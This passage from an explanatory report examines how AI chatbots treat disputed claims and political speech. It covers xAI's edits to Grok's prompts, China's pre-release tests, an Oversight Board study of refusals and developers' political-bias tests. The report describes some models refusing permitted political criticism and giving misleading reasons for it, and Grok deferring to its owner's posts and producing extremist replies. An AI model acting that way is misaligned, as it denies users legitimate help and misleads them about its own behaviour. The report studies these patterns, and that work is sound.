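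Users are more likely to see a company's terms of service, which restrict what they may do with a model. Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues collected the terms of eight companies in mid-2025. All except xAI had rules against misinformation or disinformation, but none of those seven companies both defined the term and explained what harm justified the ban. Anthropic's definition was the most detailed, while OpenAI, Meta and Alibaba gave none. xAI only asked users not to mislead people about the nature and source of what Grok produced.

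The researchers also found that some models treat the same claim differently depending on what the user wants to do with it. They asked each model to explain the arguments for disputed positions, including that COVID-19 did or did not leak from a laboratory, and to write Facebook posts promoting such positions. OpenAI's GPT-5 and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 answered all 24 requests for arguments, but GPT-5 wrote only 68% of the 40 posts and Claude Sonnet 4 only 58%. A user who wants to argue publicly for one side of an open question gets less help than one who only wants to understand it. Companies may reasonably hesitate to help with propaganda, but none of them states in its terms which claims users may promote.

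### How xAI changed Grok's answers

xAI's chatbot Grok answers users privately and also replies to public posts on X, the social network that Elon Musk owns along with xAI. In 2025 the company repeatedly changed Grok's answers by editing its system prompt.

In February, users asked Grok who spread the most misinformation. The reasoning displayed with its answer included an instruction to ignore sources that said Musk or Donald Trump spread misinformation. Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone and that the company had removed it. The instruction excluded much of the evidence for one answer to a disputed question about the company's owner, though it didn't specify what Grok should conclude.

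On 14 May, Grok began telling people about a "white genocide" in South Africa, even when they had asked about baseball or television. Musk had often promoted the idea, which a South African judge had dismissed that February as imaginary. Grok told some users that its creators had instructed it to accept the claim. xAI then said that someone, whom it did not name, had broken company policy by altering the prompt at about 3:15 a.m. California time to direct a particular answer on a political topic. It promised to publish Grok's prompts on the code-sharing site GitHub, stop employees from changing them without review, and monitor Grok's answers around the clock. The published prompt included instructions to be extremely sceptical and not to defer blindly to mainstream authority or the media.

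Musk also intervened openly. In June, Grok told a user that right-wing political violence in the United States had been more frequent and deadly than left-wing violence since 2016. Researchers disagree about how to classify and count such attacks. Musk replied that the answer was objectively false, accused Grok of parroting the traditional media and said he was working on it. In early July, xAI added instructions for Grok to assume that media viewpoints were biased and not to avoid "politically incorrect" claims if they were well substantiated.

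On 8 July, Grok posted antisemitic remarks, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI deleted posts and removed the line about politically incorrect claims from the published prompt. Four days later it apologised and gave a different cause. It said a software update had brought back old instructions for 16 hours, including one to imitate the tone of the posts Grok was answering, which had led Grok to copy extremist users. If that explanation is right, someone who read only the prompt on GitHub could not have found the cause.

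That month, when users asked the new Grok 4 for its opinion on a controversial subject, it also sometimes searched for Musk's posts before answering, although it had no explicit instruction to do so. xAI said the model had reasoned that it had no opinions of its own, so it looked for those of its company or owner. xAI then added an instruction to base answers on independent analysis.

Outsiders noticed these changes because Grok's replies were public and bizarre. They might never have noticed an edit that made private answers about, say, crime statistics slightly more sceptical of one side. But xAI could remove a bad line within hours, and publishing the prompts let outsiders check part of what shaped the answers.

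Grok's treatment of Musk has remained a problem. In November 2025 it told users that Musk was fitter than the basketball player LeBron James, and Musk blamed people for manipulating it with their questions. Musk remained in charge of xAI after his rocket company, SpaceX, bought it in February 2026. Grok has also been the most willing of the major models to discuss controversial subjects. Grok 4 answered all 64 prompts that Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues gave it in August and September 2025. An owner can encourage a model to discuss everything and still influence which answers it treats as true.

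### China's tests before release

China's rules for chatbots are based on the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which the Cyberspace Administration of China and six other government bodies brought into force on 15 August 2023. The measures cover services offered to the public in mainland China. A company that develops a model only for research or internal use doesn't have to comply.

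The measures require providers to uphold "core socialist values", an official list of twelve that includes patriotism, harmony and the rule of law. They forbid content that incites people to overthrow the state, damages the national image or undermines national unity, as well as "false and harmful information". An earlier draft would have required everything a chatbot produced to be true and accurate. The final version calls for providers to take effective steps to improve accuracy, a standard that a language model can meet.

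A technical document issued in February 2024 told companies how to comply. A national standard replaced it in November 2025 but kept largely the same tests. The standard lists 31 risks, eight of them under violations of core socialist values. Those eight include subversion, separatism, and false and harmful information, so the standard classes harmful falsehood as a political offence. Inaccurate answers in specialised services, such as medical ones, come under a separate heading.

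A company that wants to launch a chatbot first checks its training data. Staff read a random sample of at least 4,000 items, and at least 96% must be acceptable. The company then writes at least 2,000 test questions covering the listed risks and asks the model at least 1,000 of them. At least 90% of the answers must pass.

It also writes at least 500 questions that the model should refuse to answer and at least 500 that it should answer. The model must refuse at least 95% of the first set and no more than 5% of the second. Some of the questions in the second set concern China's political system, history and ethnic groups, so a company can't pass by making its model avoid politics altogether and must instead make it discuss China's political system acceptably.

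The company sends its results to the provincial office of the Cyberspace Administration, which can test the model itself before passing the application to the national office. The company may launch once the authorities have accepted its filing, as they had for 302 services by the end of 2024. After launch, a provider that finds illegal content must stop it, report it, and correct the model, for example through further training. The government sets the categories and the pass marks, but company staff write the questions and guess what officials will accept. A wrong guess may prevent the launch, so staff have good reason to be stricter than the rules require.

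Calvet-Bademunt and colleagues tested eight models and found refusals that fit these rules. Only the two Chinese models refused any of the 24 requests to explain the arguments for a position. DeepSeek-V3.1 refused five and Alibaba's Qwen3 refused six. All the refusals concerned subjects sensitive in China, such as the Tiananmen massacre, the treatment of the Uyghurs, the status of Taiwan and Xi Jinping's consolidation of power. The researchers reached Qwen3 through Google's cloud service, so its refusals probably came from the model's training and not from a filter on Alibaba's website. If so, people outside China who download the model also get the restrictions.

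The test can't show how much of this is due to the pre-release checks. Censors had already removed much discussion of these subjects from the Chinese internet, so a model trained on what remained might avoid these subjects even if no official had tested it. The researchers also asked each question only once, and only in English.

### Do Western models criticise repressive governments less?

American models face no such tests, but some are also more reluctant to criticise governments that punish criticism. The evidence comes from *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026) by the Oversight Board, the body of experts that rules on disputed content decisions at Facebook and Instagram. Meta funds the Board through a trust that the company doesn't control.

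In March 2026 the board tested ten models from Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta, OpenAI and xAI. It chose five places that actively enforce laws against criticising the authorities (Cambodia, China, Saudi Arabia, Thailand and Turkey) and five that have no such laws or rarely enforce them (Chile, Japan, Taiwan, the United Kingdom and the United States). For each place it picked four targets: a public office, a named leader, a governing institution or party, and the government as a whole.

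The researchers used seven prompts. Two asked for criticism of the target, one as a protest flyer and the other as a satirical poem. Three asked for a yes or no on whether the target was doing a good job, whether there were good reasons to support it, and whether there were good reasons to protest against it. The last two asked for a justification of violence against the target and for a violent satirical poem. The researchers sent every prompt five times, in English, from an internet address in Australia, and turned off the cloud providers' extra safety filters. Technical failures reduced the possible 14,000 answers to 13,524, which software sorted into refusals and compliant answers. On a separate sample, the software's labels matched those of human reviewers 97% of the time.

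On average, the models refused 14% of requests for a critical flyer or poem about the permissive places and 34% of those about the restrictive ones. The averages conceal large differences between models, as the Oversight Board's figures for eight of them show:

| Model | Refused, permissive places (%) | Refused, restrictive places (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash (Google) | 0 | 0 |
| Grok 4 Fast (xAI) | 0 | 0 |
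| GPT-5.2 (OpenAI) | 23 | 24 |
| Gemini 3 Pro (Google) | 1 | 30 |
| Llama 4 Maverick (Meta) | 0 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 4 | 30 |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 7 | 35 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 (Anthropic) | 16 | 59 |

The overall averages imply that the other two models, Claude Opus 4 and GPT-5 mini, together refused roughly 45% of requests about permissive places and 65% of those about restrictive ones. DeepSeek's gaps are no wider than those of Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick, so Chinese regulation can't be the general explanation. DeepSeek's models stood out instead for saying no whenever they answered whether there were good reasons to protest against Chinese authorities.

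The models often gave misleading reasons for refusing. Claude Sonnet 4 declined all five requests for a flyer against Xi Jinping, saying that it couldn't criticise him "or any other political leader", but it wrote all five flyers against Donald Trump and all five against King Charles. Gemini 3 Pro cited Thailand's law against insulting the monarchy, although the request came from Australia. The Oversight Board points out that a model's explanation of its own behaviour is not good evidence of the cause. But a user who believes the explanation will think that a general rule exists.

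When the models gave opinions, they were more likely to say that people should support permissive governments than restrictive ones, and Llama 4 Maverick never recommended supporting a restrictive one. But they were also more likely to advise against protesting in restrictive places, often because of the danger. Of the 232 answers that advised against protest in restrictive places, 57% mentioned risk, compared with 12% of the 145 such answers about permissive places. This suggests that some models apply a safety concern too broadly, since a flyer against the Saudi government could endanger someone in Riyadh but is lawful and ordinary in Brisbane.

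National laws explain only part of the pattern. Taiwan doesn't punish criticism of its leaders, but the models refused requests about it more often than requests about one of the five restrictive places. Turkey prosecutes people for insulting the president, yet Gemini 3 Pro and Llama 4 Maverick wrote every requested flyer against President Erdoğan. With only five places in each group, one or two unusual cases can shift the averages considerably.

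The Oversight Board says it cannot tell whether design or training data caused the gap. It suspects that models picked up weak associations from their training text and that post-training produced the more consistent behaviour. A single company-wide policy is an unlikely explanation at Google, where Gemini 3 Pro had a gap of 29 points and Gemini 3 Flash had none. Researchers could learn more from models with public weights, such as Llama, by comparing versions from before and after post-training. If only the later version had the gap, post-training would be the likely cause.

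The study has a narrow scope. The board tested models through developer interfaces, so people may get different answers in the companies' own apps, and it did not test other languages or users inside the restrictive countries. Some of the models were already old. The board tested Opus 4, for example, although Anthropic had released a newer version, Opus 4.5, months earlier. The study also measures whether models will criticise a government, not whether they treat claims about it as false. A model could refuse to write a flyer about Xinjiang and still describe the detention of Uyghurs accurately when asked.

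Three of the ten models had practically no gap, so developers can avoid one. But the two that never refused a flyer or poem, Gemini 3 Flash and Grok 4 Fast, also refused the fewest requests to write about violence, at 72% and 73%, while most of the others refused more than 90%. GPT-5.2 was even-handed but less useful, because it refused nearly a quarter of the requests for criticism wherever the target was.

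## How can a claim be judged settled enough to be treated as false?

OpenAI and Anthropic both want their models to speak plainly where the evidence is clear, but neither explains how to tell when it is. A developer could ask whether experts agree, follow an official body such as the US Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC), adopt fact-checkers' rulings, rely on courts, or have its own staff weigh the evidence. The table applies these tests to five claims.

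| Claim | Experts | Official bodies | Fact-checkers | Courts | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The Earth is hollow | Reject it | Rarely address it | Reject it | No ruling | Overwhelmingly against |
| Vaccines cause autism | Reject it | World Health Organization rejects it; CDC has treated it as open since November 2025 | Reject it | A US vaccine court rejected it in 2009 | Strongly against, above all for the measles vaccine |
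| COVID-19 came from a laboratory | Disagree | US intelligence agencies disagree | PolitiFact withdrew a harsh ruling on a related claim | No ruling that settles it | Inconclusive |
| The 2020 US election was stolen | Reject it | States certified the result; President Trump says it was stolen | Reject it | Rejected it | Strongly against |
| Raising the minimum wage destroys jobs | Disagree | Congressional Budget Office expects losses but gives a wide range | Rule on particular versions | No ruling | Depends on the size of the rise and on local wages |

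### Experts, courts and the evidence itself

In 1692 the astronomer Edmond Halley proposed that the Earth consisted of nested shells with space between them. Physicists later found that the planet is on average about twice as dense as the rock at its surface, and seismologists have mapped its interior from how earthquake waves pass through it. These methods are independent, so a mistake in one would not explain the result of the other. A developer can therefore call Halley's claim false without consulting any institution.

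Few developers can examine the evidence on thousands of claims like this, so they rely on other people's assessments. *Digital Platforms and Epistemic Authority*, an essay in the Texas Law Review, describes how social media companies did the same. They justified content decisions by pointing to governments, experts or their own users, and they chose when to follow each. A developer that says it only follows experts also chooses which experts to follow.

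Expert consensus is a good guide when specialists have studied the exact question and can disagree without harming their careers. Early in a crisis, they may not have had time to study it. In February 2020, 27 scientists published a statement in *The Lancet* condemning "conspiracy theories" that COVID-19 did not have a natural origin. Peter Daszak, who organised the statement, led a group that had funded research at the Wuhan Institute of Virology. The journal did not publish a fuller account of his interests until June 2021. A developer looking for a consensus in 2020 would have found the statement, but it was weak evidence of what scientists had established.

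A claim can also lack consensus because it is too vague. A small rise in the minimum wage in a rich city and a large one in a poor region may have different effects. Economists could agree about both cases and still give different answers when asked whether minimum wages destroy jobs.

A developer also cannot rely on the model to infer the consensus from its training text. Munn and colleagues warn that software that looks for truth by comparing sources may find only what the sources agree on. When a thousand articles repeat the same press release, they look like independent sources that agree.

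Courts have some advantages over experts. They hear both sides, take evidence under oath, give reasons and allow appeals. This makes their rulings useful for judging claims about the 2020 election, over which Trump and his supporters brought 64 cases. Eight prominent conservatives, several of them retired federal judges, reviewed those cases in 2022. Courts had dismissed 20 before any hearing on the merits, and the plaintiffs had withdrawn another 14. The other 30 were heard on the merits, and Trump's side won one, which involved far too few votes to change the result.

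The 34 cases that ended early show little about fraud, because a judge who dismisses a case for lack of standing hasn't examined the ballots. The other 30, together with recounts and audits, are good evidence that the claim is false. Most disputed claims never reach a court, though, and courts are less reliable on scientific questions. In 2012 a court in Rimini, Italy, accepted that the combined measles, mumps and rubella (MMR) vaccine had caused a boy's autism, and an appeal court overturned the ruling only in 2015.

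### When an official answer changes

Official bodies publish clear answers on many subjects, so they are convenient for a developer. Two reversals show how that can go wrong.

In February 2021, after consulting the World Health Organization and other health bodies, Facebook began removing the claim that COVID-19 was man-made. It stopped on 26 May, the same day President Biden ordered the intelligence agencies to investigate the virus's origin. Earlier that month, 18 scientists had written in the journal *Science* that both a natural and a laboratory origin remained viable. Little direct evidence about the origin had appeared since February. The main change was that more prominent people were willing to call the question open, so Facebook's original judgment was too confident even for the time.

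The FBI later leaned towards a laboratory accident with moderate confidence. The Department of Energy and, in January 2025, the CIA did so with low confidence. These assessments don't vindicate the claim on Facebook's list, because most agencies thought that scientists had probably not engineered the virus. A natural virus could have escaped from a laboratory that was studying it. But a moderator, or a model trained on the phrase "COVID-19 is man-made", could easily treat a laboratory escape as the same claim. The wording of a claim labelled false therefore matters as much as the evidence against it.

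The other reversal also turned a firm denial into an open question, but this time the denial had strong evidence behind it. CDC used to tell parents on its website that studies had found no link between vaccines and autism. The December 2024 version of the page, *Autism and Vaccines* (2024), also said that researchers had found no link with any vaccine ingredient. The agency replaced the page on 19 November 2025. Koda reported for CNN that Robert F. Kennedy Jr., the health secretary and a longtime critic of vaccines, had directed the change.

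In the new version of *Autism and Vaccines*, the CDC calls its earlier denial of a link "not an evidence-based claim", on the grounds that research has yet to exclude the chance that infant vaccines cause autism. The agency kept the heading "Vaccines do not cause autism" but added an asterisk. The footnote explains that the heading remains because of an agreement with the chair of the Senate health committee.

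Some of what the CDC wrote is accurate. In 2012 the Institute of Medicine, which advises the US government, found the evidence inadequate to accept or reject a link between autism and the vaccine against diphtheria, tetanus and pertussis. The CDC also acknowledges that reviews found, with a high strength of evidence, no association between autism and the MMR vaccine, but it disputes the studies behind those reviews. No medicine could meet its demand that studies rule out any possibility of harm, since researchers can only show that an effect is very unlikely or very small. The World Health Organization reviewed research published through 2025 and concluded that the most rigorous studies do not support a causal link. Autism researchers also objected, as The Transmitter reported in *Autism scientists push back on CDC’s inaccurate vaccine claims*.

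The CDC changed the page again in July 2026, while the Senate was considering Erica Schwartz, Trump's nominee to lead the agency. Senator Bill Cassidy then promised to support her, although the page still said the old statement was not evidence-based (Funk, 2026, *Cassidy Says He'll Support CDC Nominee After Changes to Agency's Autism Statement*). The Senate had confirmed her by 5 August (Cameron, 2026, *Trump CDC pick Erica Schwartz confirmed*). Later that month, Seitz and Armour (2026, *Kennedy's Quiet Hunt for Autism Culprits Stalls*) reported that Trump had issued an order on childhood vaccines and publicly blamed them for a rise in autism. Kennedy's own research had still produced no evidence of a link.

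If a developer had told its model to follow the CDC on vaccines, the model's answer could have changed for every user on 19 November 2025, without a new study or a decision by anyone at the company. In effect, a cabinet secretary would have changed the answer. The heading on the CDC's page survived only because a senator had bargained for it, which is no better a way to settle a medical question.

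Kennedy's supporters can reply that politics influenced CDC before him, too. CDC now says that health agencies used the flat denial to prevent vaccine hesitancy. Even if that is true, the motive doesn't make the denial wrong, but it is a reason not to rely on a single agency, whichever government is in power. A developer could require agreement among bodies that don't answer to the same politicians, such as health agencies in several countries and independent medical societies. That requirement would have caught the change at CDC, but it would have helped less in early 2021, when many health bodies were relying on the same few virologists.

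### How often do fact-checkers agree?

Fact-checkers cover many claims that no court or agency will ever address, and developers can easily turn fact-checkers' rulings into training data, as Raza and colleagues did. Political scientists have argued for more than a decade about whether those rulings deserve to be trusted.

In *The Epistemology of Fact Checking*, Uscinski and Butler (2013) objected that fact-checkers often treat a statement containing several facts as if it were one. "Crime rose because the mayor cut the police budget", for example, makes two factual claims and a causal one. Uscinski and Butler also objected to fact-checkers rating predictions. In their view, both practices assume that facts are unambiguous, which leaves no room for real political debate about them.

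Amazeen (2015), in *Revisiting the Epistemology of Fact-Checking*, replied that Uscinski and Butler had drawn their examples partly from organisations that don't check facts regularly or consistently, and presented a study in which fact-checkers' verdicts were highly consistent. Uscinski (2015), in *The Epistemology of Fact Checking (Is Still Naìve)*, answered that fact-checkers might agree because they share political biases, not because they have all found the truth. That is a fair objection to treating agreement as proof. Disagreement is more informative, because two conflicting verdicts on the same claim can't both be right.

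Later researchers measured how often that happens. Chloe Lim, then a doctoral student at Stanford, compared 1,178 PolitiFact rulings with 325 from the *Washington Post*'s Fact Checker. Only 77 statements appeared in both sets, according to *Fact checking*. The two organisations gave the same rating to 49 of them and close ratings to another 22, so they agreed on 64%, or on 92% if close ratings count. Marginal Revolution's *Checking how fact-checkers check?* (2017) quotes the abstract of Lim's draft, which reports a Cohen's kappa of 0.52. Kappa is 0 when raters agree no more often than by chance and 1 when they agree perfectly. Lim considered 0.52 much too low by the standards of social science, so the level of agreement can look reassuring or worrying depending on how it is measured.

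In *"Fact-checking" fact checkers*, Lee, Xiong and colleagues (2023) used software to match claims across more than 22,000 articles from Snopes and PolitiFact. They found 749 Snopes claims that PolitiFact had also checked, about 6% of the total, and the two sites gave identical ratings to 521 of them (69.6%). After reading the other 228, they concluded that only one was a true contradiction. Most of the other differences came from different rating scales, a different emphasis, or claims that weren't quite the same.

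That conclusion is too generous for a developer deciding what is settled. In 13 of the cases that Lee and colleagues explained away, Snopes had called a claim unproven and PolitiFact had called it false. One concerned a rumour that the rapper DMX had received a COVID-19 vaccine days before a heart attack, which Snopes rated unproven on 9 April 2021 and PolitiFact rated false three days later. A model would treat the rumour as unproven or false depending on which ruling it was trained on.

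Allen, Arechar and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling up fact-checking using the wisdom of crowds*, avoided the matching problem by giving three professional fact-checkers the same 207 news articles, which Facebook's software had flagged for checking. All three chose the same category (true, misleading, false or can't tell) for only 49.3% of the articles. Two of the three agreed on another 42.0%, and all three differed on the remaining 8.7%. The multi-rater kappa was 0.38. The fact-checkers' more detailed accuracy scores had a correlation of 0.56 on political articles and 0.69 on the others. These figures are probably the most relevant for a developer, because the fact-checkers could not skip the hard cases.

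### Why mixed claims divide them

Fact-checkers agree much more at the extremes. Markowitz, Levine and colleagues (2023), in *Cross-checking journalistic fact-checkers*, looked at 513 statements by Trump as president that PolitiFact had rated half true or worse. The *Washington Post*'s database of false and misleading claims included 77.4% of them. Where both organisations graded how bad a statement was, their grades had a moderate correlation of 0.45. They agreed almost perfectly on statements that PolitiFact rated "pants on fire", but for half-truths the *Post*'s grades looked random. The *Post*'s database contained no statements it considered true, so the comparison could reveal only some kinds of disagreement.

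A plain falsehood is easy to judge because every reasonable way of checking it gives the same result. With a mixed claim, the checker has to decide which part matters most, whether to judge the literal words or what listeners will take from them, and how much missing context to forgive. In 2022 people claimed that members of Congress had given themselves a 21% pay rise. Snopes rated this false because salaries had not changed. PolitiFact rated a similar claim only mostly false because the budgets for members' offices had gone up. Both fact-checkers had found the same facts but differed over how much credit to give.

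The rating scales add to the problem, because a checker unsure how to rate a half-truth has to consider a grade on each side, while an outrageous claim has only one neighbouring grade. Bill Adair, who created PolitiFact's scale, told Poynter (2017) that ratings aren't perfect but help readers who want to know a statement's relative accuracy. That defence is reasonable for readers, who can see the article underneath, but a developer that reduces the six grades to true and false loses the information about relative accuracy.

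Using only the harshest rulings, as Raza and colleagues did, avoids most of this disagreement but not errors that all the checkers share. In September 2020 PolitiFact rated the claim that the COVID-19 virus was man-made in a Wuhan laboratory "pants on fire". It withdrew the ruling in May 2021, saying that scientists now disputed the assertions it had relied on, and described the claim as unsupported and in dispute. A developer who had copied the rulings in 2020 would have needed to notice the withdrawal and retrain the model.

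There are also fewer fact-checkers to consult. The Duke Reporters' Lab (2026) counted 437 active fact-checking projects worldwide on 1 June 2026, down from 464 in 2024. The *Washington Post* has dropped its Fact Checker column, so nobody can repeat Lim's comparison on new claims.

### Probabilities, sources and dates

A developer can design a model's answers to include how likely a claim is, who holds which view, and when the answer was last correct, instead of labeling the claim "true" or "false".

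The Congressional Budget Office, which analyses policy for the US Congress, gave an answer of the first kind in 2019. Its middle estimate was that raising the federal minimum wage to $15 by 2025 would eliminate 1.3 million jobs, with a two-in-three chance that the loss would be between about zero and 3.7 million. Job losses were therefore likely but could be negligible, and the estimate applied only to that particular increase. The claims "minimum wages destroy jobs" and "minimum wages don't destroy jobs" both leave out these qualifications.

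Probabilities are useful only if they are calibrated, meaning that about 80% of the claims a model rates as 80% likely are true. Researchers can test calibration on questions that get an answer, such as who will win an election, but they can't check a probability for the laboratory theory unless someone establishes where the virus came from. Models can also misstate the uncertainty in their sources. When the CIA reported "low confidence" in a laboratory origin, it was describing the quality of its information. It still considered that origin more likely than a natural one, so a model that wrote "the CIA thinks a leak is unlikely" would reverse the finding.

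Attribution, or reporting who says what, avoids presenting a view as the model's own, but the choice of source can mislead. "According to CDC, studies have not ruled out that vaccines cause autism" accurately reports the agency's position but is a bad answer to a worried parent. A better answer would add that the agency changed its position in November 2025 at Kennedy's direction, that no new evidence of a link prompted the change, and that the World Health Organization disagrees.

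Adding the date is easy and often helps the most. Snopes and PolitiFact may both have been right about DMX on the days they published. A March 2021 answer about the laboratory theory would look less authoritative in June if it were dated. Immunization makes this hard, because a model doesn't store a date with each claim it has learned to reject. The developer could at least give every claim on its list a review date.

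### The danger of false balance

Critics of this approach fear that it makes weak claims look respectable. Journalists have long faced the same complaint when they quote two sides and leave readers to guess which is right. *Fact-checking, False Balance and ‘Fake News’* argues that journalists' reluctance to judge their sources has made it harder for them to separate fact from fiction. People with money or power can exploit that reluctance. "Doubt is our product", a tobacco executive wrote in 1969, when the evidence that smoking causes cancer was already strong. If a model reports every dispute, anyone who can afford to start one can change its answer.

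A model can describe a disagreement without giving each side equal weight. For example, it can say that courts, recounts and state officials of both parties found no fraud large enough to change the result of the 2020 presidential election, and that Trump still disputes this. If asked whether the Earth is hollow, the model should just say no, because even mentioning the other side would be misleading.

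Deciding how much weight each side deserves takes the same judgment as deciding what to call false, so these alternatives don't remove the developer's power, but they do make its mistakes easier to see and fix. If a model's answer in 2020 had been that most virologists favoured a natural origin for COVID-19 but that direct evidence was scarce, its developer would have had little to correct a year later. If the answer had been that the laboratory theory was a debunked conspiracy theory, the developer would have had to reverse it, and users who had believed it would have had reason to doubt the model's answers about vaccines too.

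Some people argue that a model should deny a false claim more firmly when the claim can do harm. A parent who reads a hesitant answer about whether the MMR vaccine causes autism may skip the vaccine, and measles can kill a child. That risk is a good reason for a model to recommend the vaccine clearly and put the strong evidence first, but it doesn't justify claiming that researchers have studied every infant vaccine equally well. A parent who later reads the Institute of Medicine's reports will find that they haven't.

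## Do models favour one political side, and would correcting that cost accuracy?

Most tests find that chatbots lean left by American standards, though the size of the lean varies between tests. Correcting it by making a model reject equal numbers of claims from each party could make the model less accurate, because the parties may not make equal numbers of false claims. A developer could instead make the model apply the same standard of evidence to both parties, which need not reduce its accuracy.

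### Why a shared slant worries critics

If nearly all chatbots lean the same way, people of every party get their summaries and explanations from models with similar blind spots, and they can't avoid the lean by switching chatbots as they could by switching newspapers. Rozado (2025) warns in *Measuring Political Preferences in AI Systems* that this could leave society with fewer perspectives on hard problems. The shared lean could also divide the public into people who treat AI answers as authoritative and people who dismiss them as manipulation.

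Some evidence suggests that a model's slant can move votes. *A Practical Definition of Political Neutrality for AI* (Stray, 2025) describes an experiment from early 2024 in which Yujin Potter, Dawn Song and colleagues had voters discuss politics with several models. The models were instructed to include their own thoughts but not to persuade anyone. People of all political orientations became more likely to say they would vote for Biden, by up to two percentage points. Stray points out that this doesn't prove bias, since good arguments ought to change minds. But a voter can't tell whether a model gave the best arguments on both sides or only on one.

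The people who build models also differ politically from the people who use them. Employees of large American technology companies have long given most of their political donations to Democrats, and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta are all headquartered around San Francisco. Rozado adds that journalists and academics, whose writing is part of the training text, lean left in many Western countries, though he thinks their work is only a small part of that text. This doesn't mean that staff set out to help a party, and Rozado suggests that raters may follow the norms around them or guess what their employer wants. A team whose members mostly agree may also fail to notice when an answer presents a contested view as common sense. Developers have published little about the politics of the people who write their rules or rate their models' answers, so this part of the critics' case rests on inference.

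### Rozado's four methods

Rozado published his report through the Manhattan Institute, a conservative American think tank. He tested 20 chatbots, six base models (which have gone through pretraining only) and two models trained to lean left or right.

For his first method, he found the 1,000 two-word phrases that most distinguished Republicans' remarks in Congress between 2010 and 2022, and the 1,000 that most distinguished Democrats'. "Balanced budget" and "illegal immigrants" are Republican phrases, while "gun violence" and "voting rights" are Democratic ones. He then had the models write policy recommendations and comments on public figures, and measured which party's phrasing the text resembled more. All 20 chatbots were closer to the Democrats. To check the method, he applied it to a million articles from 48 news outlets, and the results had a correlation of 0.80 with the outlets' bias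 ratings from the company AllSides. He concedes that Democratic phrases may just be more common in everyday English. Even the model trained to lean right used Republican phrases only slightly more than Democratic ones.

Next, he had OpenAI's GPT-4o mini label the recommendations, which covered 27 policy topics, as left-leaning, centrist or right-leaning. It labelled most of each chatbot's recommendations left-leaning. GPT-4o mini also rated the tone of passages about 290 politicians, judges and journalists, and the chatbots generally wrote more warmly about those on the left. Any slant in GPT-4o mini could have distorted both results.

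Finally, he gave each model three political quizzes, ten times each. On average, the chatbots scored left of centre on both economic and social questions, and the base models scored near the centre.

Rozado put the four results on a common scale and averaged them. Google's small Gemma 1.1 2B scored as the least slanted chatbot, followed by xAI's Grok, while two other Google models, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Flash, scored as the most slanted. Rozado warns that a different mix of methods might produce a different ranking.

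### What users notice

The political scientists Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall asked ordinary Americans to judge the political slant of 24 models from eight companies. They put 30 political questions to the models and showed people the answers in pairs, without naming the models. According to Polarization Research Lab's *Model Slant dashboard shows how American partisans view LLMs* (2025), they collected 180,126 evaluations from 10,007 people, and Democrats and Republicans agreed that nearly all the models favoured Democratic views. The Democrats' agreement matters because they had no obvious reason to complain about a slant in their favour.

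In *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025), people saw the strongest left-leaning slant in OpenAI's models, four times as strong as in Google's. xAI's models came second, although Elon Musk promotes them as unbiased. Google's and DeepSeek's models were, on average, statistically indistinguishable from neutral. This nearly reverses Rozado's ranking, in which Grok did well and Gemini badly. The two studies may have used different versions of these models, but they also measured different things, since a reader can find an answer fair even if it uses one party's vocabulary.

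One question was whether the United States should keep the death penalty. A model from Alibaba answered that abolition "promotes fairness and shows that human life is always valuable". The answer didn't mention victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it left-leaning. When the researchers instructed models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and of higher quality.

Hall accepts that what users think is neutral may not be correct. Most of the 30 questions were about values, so the study barely tested how people would rate a plain statement of an unwelcome fact. Hall suspects that some would see the factual tone itself as biased.

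### OpenAI and Anthropic test their own models

OpenAI's *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025) describes a test with about 500 prompts. It covers 100 topics, each with five questions that range from emotionally charged liberal wording through neutral to emotionally charged conservative wording. On border policy, for example, the neutral question asks about security, humanitarian concerns and the economy, while the charged conservative one asserts that the country is being invaded. GPT-5, in its "thinking" version, graded the answers on five axes:

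- user invalidation, or dismissing the user's viewpoint beyond factual disagreement
- user escalation, or amplifying the user's political stance
- personal political expression, or presenting political opinions as the model's own
- asymmetric coverage, or stressing one side where several legitimate views exist
- political refusals, or declining to engage without a valid reason.

Bias scores on OpenAI's test run from 0 to 1, and lower is better. The older models o3 and GPT-4o had worst-case scores of 0.138 and 0.107, and the GPT-5 models scored about 30% lower than their predecessors. Charged liberal prompts made the models less objective than charged conservative ones did. OpenAI also applied the test to real ChatGPT traffic and estimated that fewer than 0.01% of all answers showed signs of political bias. Most of ChatGPT's answers have nothing to do with politics, so the rate for political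 answers could be higher. If one conversation in thirty is about public affairs, as in the Rutgers study, up to about 0.3% of answers on such subjects could show bias. That is still low, but OpenAI set the standard, wrote the sample answers that guided the grader and built the grader. It also left out answers that depend on web search.

A month later Anthropic published its own test, *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025). Fortune (2025) reported that new federal procurement rules were making complaints of bias a business risk at the time. The test uses 1,350 pairs of prompts on 150 topics. The two prompts in each pair make the same kind of request from opposing sides, such as an essay for a Republican health policy and one for a Democratic policy. A model scores well on even-handedness if it answers both with similar depth, engagement and strength of evidence. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored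 97%, Grok 4 96%, Claude Opus 4.1 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 94%, GPT-5 89% and Llama 4 Maverick 66%.

Claude Sonnet 4.5 did the grading, and Anthropic had GPT-5 grade a sample as well. The two models agreed on even-handedness 92% of the time, compared with 85% for human graders in a similar exercise, but they could still share a slant. The two models' grades differed most for Llama 4. According to Anthropic's *Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude*, GPT-5 sometimes passed a pair in which one answer merely described the issue as complex, whereas Claude marked it down. The comparison between companies was also uneven, because Anthropic tested Claude, Grok and Llama with their system prompts and GPT-5 and Gemini without any.

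Newer Claude models score higher. In a 2026 system card (a technical report on a new model), Anthropic gave Claude Mythos 5.1 a score of 98.3% without a system prompt, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The score rose because Mythos 5.1 treated political sides more equally when asked for humorous political stories and persuasive arguments.

The Decoder's *Anthropic steers Claude to acknowledge conservative positions* objects that Anthropic is fitting Claude to current American political demands, and cites a training instruction to respect traditional values. Anthropic says it began training on such traits in early 2024, before the present administration took office. A more basic problem is that the test measures equal treatment, not accuracy. A model that argued equally well that vaccines do and don't cause autism would get full marks for that pair.

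### A harder test in 2026

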